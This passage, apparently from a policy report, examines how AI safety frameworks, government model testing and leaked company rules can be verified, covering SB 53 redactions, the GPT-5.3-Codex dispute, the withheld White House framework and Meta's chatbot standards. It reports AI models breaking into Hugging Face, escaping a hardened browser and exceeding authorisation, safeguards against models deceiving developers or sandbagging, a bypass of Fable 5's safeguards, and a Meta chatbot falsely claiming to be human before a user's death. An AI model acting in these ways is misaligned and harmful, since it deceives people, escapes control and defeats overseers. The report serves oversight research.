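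In California, the note probably satisfies the duty to describe and justify the redaction. Its reason is convincing for the name of the task, since an attacker could learn from it what to work on, but weak for the percentages, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. A court might well find that removing the percentages was not "necessary", but only the attorney general can bring the case, and the act doesn't give that office the full text. To get it, the state would have to use its general powers of investigation, or sue first and obtain the text as evidence. The text probably still exists because of the five-year rule.

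Members of the public can complain to the attorney general, but only someone who has read a withheld passage, such as an employee, can explain what is wrong with it. SB 53 may protect an employee who does so.

Suppose a new model scores 45% and the company raises the pass mark to 60%. If the change is material, the company must publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It might redact the new figure too, but readers would learn that something in the threshold had changed. If the company had kept the pass mark in an internal manual from the start, the public would not see any sign of the change.

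New York's rules would lead to the same results from January, unless the new office requires companies to send in their frameworks. Officials in Brussels would see the original figures within about a week, and the change soon after the company confirmed it. They could ask why the pass mark rose just after a model exceeded it. They could also compare the pass mark with other signatories', which an outside evaluator with access to only one company can't do. But the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential business information, and the code doesn't require the company's public summary to mark what it leaves out.

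| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU, for signatories of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who routinely sees the full threshold | No official | No official, unless the new office makes a rule | The AI Office |
| Who can challenge the redaction | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, in court | The AI Office can question the company, and the Commission can enforce the Act |
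| What the public learns | That the company removed something, what kind of thing, and why | The same | Possibly a summary, with no sign of what is missing |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most leading companies do business in all three places, so the rules overlap. A reader in California may see only a note about a redaction, while an official in Brussels sees the redacted percentages. That official could quickly tell whether the company's stated reason for the redaction was honest, but has no duty to tell California officials or the public.

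### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable only if they are in the framework the act refers to. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

The objection to this arrangement is that it prevents the attorney general from enforcing the better-known promises. California can fine a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If "framework" means only the compliance document, Anthropic could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as publishing regular risk reports, without breaking the law. Yet journalists, employees and outside graders are generally referring to that policy when they discuss what Anthropic has promised.

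Anthropic reasonably argues that the threat of fines encourages vague wording, and that keeping a voluntary policy separate lets a company try out commitments it might have to revise.

The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition whatever Anthropic calls it, so the attorney general could argue that both documents count as frameworks. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it would probably cover a false claim to have followed the voluntary policy. But openly breaking a promise is not a misleading statement, so the ban would not make the voluntary policy binding.

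In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The act would not have prevented this either, even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the company's only framework. Anthropic would have had to publish and explain the change, which it did anyway.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

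OpenAI had applied some safeguards against people misusing the model. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model, according to its developer page *Cyber Safety*. The allegation concerned safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that the High rating made these safeguards compulsory and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

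OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had written in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

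Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and found them unambiguous. He suggested that OpenAI should have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it hadn't followed it. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

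The framework is public, so anyone can interpret its wording. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI broke its framework whatever the model's test results showed. The act's good-faith exception wouldn't clearly help OpenAI, because it applies to misleading statements, not failures to comply. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and an outsider would need the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning to judge that. OpenAI chose the tests, assessed the results and interpreted the rule that made them decisive.

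The timing counts against OpenAI, because it explained its reading in a safety report published with the model, when the clarification was most useful to the company. But an honest drafting mistake would look much the same from outside, and OpenAI could have concluded long before the release that the safeguards made sense only for autonomous models. Dated drafts and approval records could show when it reached that view.

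The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, "even to confirm or deny" that one existed. It has announced no finding or penalty over the release. California sued OpenAI in November, but the meaning of the disputed clause is still unsettled. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company writes its own plan, can change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

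A similar complaint could be harder to bring today. If someone now accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that only its newer Frontier Governance Framework is legally enforceable. Anthropic could make the same argument about its compliance framework.

### An incident outside the reporting rules

OpenAI itself disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later. California's AI law didn't require the companies to report any of these incidents to the state, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

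The definition of a "critical safety incident" covers theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control of a model, if either injures or kills someone, as well as harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion fits none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company is the first to judge whether it does, and if the company files no report, officials have little chance to disagree.

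On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This was a notable change, because OpenAI hadn't supported SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. But the proposal was narrow and closely matched an incident OpenAI had already disclosed.

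### Can officials check on the public's behalf?

The argument for giving regulators access is that they can read what would be dangerous to publish. Whether this makes up for what the public can't see depends on what regulators are entitled to examine, whether their staff can understand it, and what they may say about it afterwards.

California's officials mostly receive summaries that the companies write, and SB 53 doesn't let them inspect a model, interview staff or demand the evidence behind a summary. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and for leaving enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism fits the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which a watchdog and a journalist brought to light. The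 attorney general can still investigate under other laws, but first needs a reason to do so.

California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final version left it out, according to CSIS. New York also removed such a requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois has since approved a law that includes one. The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but it lets the Commission test models itself, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials.

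Few governments have enough people who can judge this material. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The state can attract experts, but it competes for them with the companies it oversees. Since working on the guide, one member of its writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. New York plans to charge developers for the cost of its office, which should help it pay salaries but won't increase the number of experts.

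Even a well-staffed authority can do little to inform the public if it must keep what it learns confidential. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but the report can include only anonymous, combined figures and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few large developers, the report may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous. The state's act doesn't require any public report on the internal-use summaries. New York's first report is due in 2028 and may include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", which gives its officials more discretion over what to publish.

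Officials could publish something like METR's redaction statements. An official who had read a company's full framework could confirm that each redaction matched its stated reason, and say whether the missing text would make a reader more or less worried. This wouldn't reveal any test questions or trade secrets. METR did this for Anthropic's monitoring, and it should be easier for an official who can't lose access by displeasing the company. None of the three sets of rules requires officials to do it.

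Confidential access works best for questions with definite answers, such as whether a company ran a promised test on time or changed a pass mark after seeing a score. It works less well for ambiguous evidence, such as the evidence on Anthropic's research speed, because more people need to examine it than confidential access allows.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state accredit organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said AB 1405's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws regulate who may audit compliance with state law, but they don't require any developer to have an audit, despite the CBS headline, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation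 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for ten years. They must register from 2029, although an executive order of 18 September brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

That order also set up an expert group, and on 18 November Newsom published recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit AI systems that design their own successors. If legislators adopt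 the proposals, California's minimum standard will no longer depend on each company's own framework, but legislators will still have to decide how much of the independent verifiers' findings to make public.

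## The unpublished White House testing framework

Under the state laws, officials mostly read what companies write about their models. The federal government also tests some models itself before release, but the White House will not publish the framework for those tests. Outsiders therefore have little more information for judging the government's checks than for judging the companies' own.

### The order, the framework and the refusal

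President Trump set up the scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

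In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners. News reports usually describe them as coming before public release, but the public may have to wait longer.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the text on 4 August with a larger group including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the text, so even participating companies rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

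The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House urging it to publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

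Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The government first released 132 pages, almost all of them greyed out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

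Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the government's refusal. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the scheme's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by 6 November, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling or a release since.

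The government is withholding the framework partly under a national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. Its use of that exemption appears to conflict with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been mistaken. A judge could settle the matter by reading the seven pages in private.

### What outsiders cannot tell

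People who attended the meetings, or heard about them, have described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. One person told Axios in September that the definition amounts to telling companies that they know a frontier model when they are making one. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several parts of the administration take part. The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

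These leaks cover the procedure, but an auditor would mostly want to know about the tests and their results.

| Question | What the public knows | What the public does not know |
|---|---|---|
| What do officials test? | Advanced hacking ability, using classified tests | The tasks, and whether officials also test for other dangers |
| What result is good enough? | A classified threshold determines which models are covered | The threshold, and whether a model can fail the review |
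| Which companies take part? | OpenAI has confirmed one review under the framework | The full list, and whether anyone has refused |
| What did the reviews find? | A few remarks by OpenAI's chief executive | The results, and what officials asked companies to change |

The public does not know whether models have to meet a pass mark. The order describes a threshold for deciding which models to review, but no score that a model needs before release. There may be no pass mark if the review is only advisory, but if officials do apply one, the scheme is much closer to licensing than the White House admits.

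OpenAI's Astra shows how little a review adds to what the public knows. In early September, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *ألتمان*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives the details. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its previous model. The company planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

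Sam Altman then confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, he said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", and called the process productive. By 9 September OpenAI had released the model. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Outsiders cannot tell how long officials had the model, whether they repeated OpenAI's tests, whether they also measured about 91.5%, or whether they asked for changes.

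Altman was more forthcoming in July about GPT-5.6, which officials reviewed before the framework was finished. According to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, he said OpenAI had made "many changes" as the government's testers found problems, and in other cases had told them it thought the behaviour was good. This is some evidence that the testers were competent, and Altman praised their technical skill. His account also shows that the two sides sometimes disagreed, but not what they disagreed about or whether officials accepted OpenAI's answers.

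Later in September, OpenAI canceled the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The tests described in the order measure how well a model can hack, not whether it stays within its instructions. As far as the public knows, a model could pass the government's review and still have the fault that stopped this release.

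### Whether the voluntary scheme works as licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter. The letter required an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

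The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the letter followed news that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

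OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The full release came on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that these steps together amount to licensing, though none of them does alone. After the action against Anthropic, every developer knew what might happen if it turned down a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the scheme "de facto licensing", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

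The government says participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A senior official described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to the legal forum Just Security, the president could not have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

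The government is right about the order, but the order does not settle how the scheme works in practice. Export controls rest on a separate law, and a company can fear them regardless of the order. The withheld messages to AI companies somewhat support Conner's view, since they show officials clearing named partners for early access between late June and mid-September. But the names came from customer lists submitted to the government, presumably by the developers. Approving partners for early access is also a weaker form of control than approving a public release.

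The best test would be a company that refused a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences, but no such case is public. The clearest examples of government pressure also predate the framework, so companies may now be cooperating because they find the reviews useful, because they are afraid, or both. The exclusion of open models complicates the licensing argument, because a developer can apparently avoid review by letting anyone download its model. Most leading American companies would lose much of their business by doing that, though, so it may not be a practical option for them.

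### The accord on outside auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a separate accord. It covers how companies control their models, and the government does not do the testing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will set up "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open turning these steps into law later.

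*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories are to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says the controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

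None of the reported terms requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The roadmap is the only item that companies have agreed to announce. The terms also set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report in the spring, and show it only to the board committee without breaking the accord. The public would learn more if the auditor had the right to publish independently, as METR does under its current arrangement with Anthropic, but that depends on each company's contract.

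### Secret tests and publishable rules

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Publishing them could help attackers and spoil the tests for later models, as with companies' own weapons tests. Tests designed with the NSA's help might also reveal which attacks the agency thinks are possible. Protect Democracy accepts this and does not ask for the classified tests or the threshold to be published. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* also supports specific restrictions on dangerous details, but argues that the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria are safe to publish.

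If the government published an exact threshold, a company could aim just below it. Tech Policy Press makes this point about thresholds based on computing power, since developers can stay under them and still use later training to change what a model can do. But a voluntary scheme needs companies to come forward, and they cannot easily do so without knowing which models are covered. Semafor reports that some firms that officials never briefed may not opt in for this reason. OpenAI has published a written description of its Critical level without releasing its test material. The government could define a covered model in the same way and keep the scores classified.

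There is less reason to hide which companies take part. OpenAI has disclosed its own reviews, and Google announced in July that it had given the government a model before release. Publishing a list would pressure companies that stay out and make the scheme somewhat less voluntary, but that objection is about fairness rather than national security.

The identities of trusted partners are more sensitive, because a public list would show hackers whose accounts to steal to get an unusually capable hacking model. But complete secrecy makes favouritism easy to hide. Conner imagines the administration giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other. Published criteria would make such a choice harder to defend, and members of Congress could read the names in confidence to check that officials had followed the criteria.

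The government could wait to publish results until the company has released the model and repaired any serious flaw. It could then state how long officials had the model, which dangers they tested for, whether they found a serious problem, and whether they still had objections at release. For Astra, this would take a few sentences and would not help an attacker. Companies might advertise a favourable statement as a federal endorsement, so any statement would need to make clear how narrow the tests were.

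Federal testers already publish findings about Chinese models. According to National Law Review, in 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier and compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with an American model released about six months earlier. Comparisons of general ability are less sensitive than the results of a classified hacking test, but the government has still published more of its assessment of GLM-5.2 than of Astra.

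## Meta's chatbot rules, leaked to Reuters in 2025

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz saw Meta's internal chatbot standards himself, whereas much of what the public knows about the White House framework comes from people who described it to reporters. On 14 August 2025, he reported that Meta's standards allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, although the company said its policies prohibited this.

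The leak is good evidence that an AI company's internal standards can differ from its public ones. But the leaked rules covered everyday chatbot content, and Meta has a separate published framework for catastrophic risks, so the leak is no evidence that Meta departs from that framework.

### What the standards allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Horwitz's articles, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The articles appear in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

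The standards relied heavily on examples, pairing possible requests with sample answers or images labelled acceptable or unacceptable. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl but not one child impaling another. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, it could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish. An "acceptable" answer was one Meta would tolerate, though the company wrote that such answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

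Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and included sample dialogue for romantic roleplay with a minor. They also allowed some comments on a young child's attractiveness but prohibited language that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so the drafters had evidently considered where to set the limit.

Horwitz asked Meta about these passages and several others:

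| Subject | What the standards allowed | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic roleplay with minors | Allowed, with sample dialogue | Called the passages erroneous and removed them |
| Romantic roleplay with adults | Allowed | Left the rule unchanged |
| False information, including about medical treatment | Allowed, because no policy required accuracy | Left the rule unchanged |
| Arguments that demean people because of their race | Allowed on request, despite a general ban on hate speech | No comment |
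| Chatbots telling users that they are real people | No restriction | Declined to say why |

The missing restriction in the last row may have contributed to a death. In March 2025 a Meta chatbot repeatedly assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments, that it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to catch a train there and died of his injuries. Horwitz found no rule in the standards against a chatbot claiming to be real or proposing a meeting.

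### Meta's confirmation and its claim of error

Horwitz did not say who had shown him the document, but Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that it was authentic, so readers did not have to trust an anonymous source. They could see only the passages that Reuters chose to quote or describe. Meta had removed the permission for romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about it earlier that month. Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies prohibited content that sexualised children. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* recounts that he also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

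Meta refused to give Reuters the revised document. The public learned about later rules through another leak, this time to Business Insider. According to TechBriefly (2025), those guidelines for contractors prohibited romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, and barred the chatbot from giving minors advice about intimacy. Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy, Fox News reported. If so, Meta's public and internal rules now agreed on this subject, but outsiders knew this only because of the leak.

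The standards contained a general permission as well as examples, which makes Meta's claim of error harder to accept, although reviewers could easily miss one bad example in 200 pages. Internal messages also suggest that Meta had deliberately chosen to allow some romantic chat with teenagers. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the messages for a lawsuit against Meta, and they became public on 26 January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors, court filing* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, describes emails, chat messages and a meeting summary, but doesn't mention any release of the standards themselves.

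According to the messages, staff were working in March 2024 on "Romance AI chatbots" that minors would be allowed to use. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

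The messages don't show anyone deciding to allow romantic talk with younger children. One employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. The state selected the messages, and Zuckerberg wrote none of those it cited. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". Meta's explanation is therefore plausible for the passages about young children, but much less plausible for the permission as a whole.

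### The inquiries and the changes for teenagers

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters report. In his letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) asked for:

- every draft and final version of the standards
- a list of the products they governed, with the enforcement manuals and known exceptions
- safety reviews, incident logs and anything prepared for senior leaders about the risks
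- drafts of what Meta had told users, regulators and Congress about the safety of minors
- records of who had changed the standards, when and why, and what had then changed in the products.

An auditor would want much the same material. With it, Hawley could compare the rule with Meta's public claims and check whether a change to the written rule had changed how the chatbots behaved. But he could ask for the standards by title only because of the leak.

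In September, Senator Markey (2025) also asked for a copy of the standards, and asked whether Meta's red teamers, the staff who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, used them. If they did, they might have seen a chatbot flirt with a tester posing as a child and recorded no fault.

Meta missed Hawley's first deadline, which it blamed on a technical problem, then began handing over documents, according to Fox News. Werner (2025) wrote in *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, an article for an AI auditing firm, that senators considered the response incomplete and that the inquiry was still active in November 2025. Neither senator appears to have published the standards.

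State officials also reacted quickly. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and twelve other companies, warning them to protect children from sexual conversations with chatbots. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) says the signatories came from 44 states, but MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025) gives the more exact count of 42 states and two territories. The letter was not a legal action. Texas had opened an investigation into Meta a week earlier, but PPC Land reports that it concerned privacy and misleading mental health services, so it may have had little to do with the leak.

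Meta made its products stricter in two steps. By late August 2025, according to Werner, it had announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content with teenagers. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version. The first step came within weeks of the leak and was very probably a response to it. The second came shortly before the New Mexico trial, so the lawsuit may have mattered as much as the leak.

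### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico won $942 million in its case against Meta, but not because of the leaked rules. The state sued in December 2023, before Meta released the chatbots at issue, and most of the case concerned social media. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm its platforms caused, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

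The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with Meta's chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The judge based his finding about sexualised use of the chatbots on expert testimony, and his reasons for this part of the order do not mention the leaked standards.

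An internal rule that Meta could once change without telling anyone is now partly a legal duty in one state. The order lasts five years, though an appeal can pause that period if Meta posts a bond. Meta must file a public compliance report every June and December, but it does not have to publish the instructions it gives the people who train its chatbots. The judge excluded WhatsApp from his orders, so it is unclear whether the ban covers Meta's chatbots there.

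### What an audit could have found without the leak

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, and the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action issued a warning that month, according to Common Dreams. At that point outsiders knew about the behaviour but not the rule, and could not tell why the chatbots behaved that way.

Suppose a tester opens an account as a 14-year-old and holds the same conversation with the chatbot 100 times, and it turns romantic in 60 of them. The tester couldn't tell from these results whether Meta had allowed this in writing, banned it but enforced the ban badly, or never written a rule about it. Without the leak, Meta could have blamed poor enforcement for all 60 conversations, and nobody outside the company could have shown otherwise.

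The reason matters because each cause needs a different fix. Better filters can help enforce a ban on romantic conversations, but they won't help if the people who set them up have been told to allow those conversations. False medical answers are even harder to interpret from outside. Chatbots make factual mistakes anyway, so a tester would probably have taken a false statement about cancer treatment for an ordinary error and not guessed that Meta's standards classed such answers as acceptable.

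The standards drew one of their lines at age 13, so a more careful tester who varied only the user's stated age might have found a sudden change in the chatbot's responses there. That would suggest a deliberate policy, though it could also reflect an unintended pattern in the training data. It wouldn't reveal the policy's wording, its exceptions or who had approved it.

Reading the rule without testing the chatbot would not have been enough either, because a chatbot may often give answers that its developer forbids and rarely give some that its developer permits. Deleting a sentence from a manual does not by itself change a model that the company has already trained. The programmer Willison (2025) called such manuals "some of the best documentation out there" of how these systems can be expected to behave, but an auditor would still need to check that they behave that way.

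Testers also have to keep their questions secret. In a separate set of leaked documents, Reuters found that Meta had worked out which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta was also removing the advertisements from its platforms. Meta did remove those advertisements, but the regulators' searches then made the rest of the platform look cleaner than it was. Nothing in the reports suggests that Meta did this with its chatbots.

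Some kinds of audit would have missed the problem even with full access. A compliance review against the internal standards would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child, because the standards allowed it. A published count of violations would have left out the conversation for the same reason. An expert witness in the New Mexico court made a similar criticism of Meta's public reports on harmful content, testifying that they measure the company's success at detecting problems, not how common the problems are.

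An auditor who could read the standards and was free to compare them with Meta's stated policy would have found the conflict easily, without technical skill. Meta would have struggled to claim that secrecy protected the public, since the rule on romantic chat contained no dangerous knowledge. A company could reasonably withhold the wording of some examples, which users might exploit to get around the filters, and still publish the rule they illustrate.

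One leak cannot show how common such conflicts are. Journalists have little reason to report on an internal manual that matches a company's public policy, so the cases that become known are probably worse than average. Severe risks are also harder for outsiders to check than chatbot behavior. Anyone with an account could see how Meta's chatbots behaved, but the public cannot test an unreleased model, and few outsiders have the expertise to judge whether a released one would help someone build a weapon.

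## Leaks from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

The chatbot rules leaked to Reuters were strong evidence because Meta confirmed they were genuine. Three leaks in the autumn of 2026 provided more mixed evidence. In late September, reporters described Anthropic's confidential share prospectus. In October, Politico obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. In November, Axios reported what insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI thought of their companies' strongest unreleased models.

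Assessing a leak takes more than confirming that it is authentic, because a genuine sentence can mislead out of context, and the leaker may have chosen it for a reason. It also matters whether the company's private position differs from its public one, and whether the leak led the company to correct or disclose anything.

| Question | Draft bill | Share prospectus | Insiders' account |
|---|---|---|---|
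| Was it authenticated? | Yes, Anthropic confirmed it the same day | Yes, by Anthropic's own filing four weeks later | No, though public events support parts of it |
| Was it complete? | A full copy was circulating by the next day | Excerpts at first, then the full filing | No, readers have only what Axios reported |
| Who released it, and why? | Unknown, but several congressional offices had copies | Unknown, but it was circulating among investors | More than two dozen people, some of them worried that profit will come before safety |
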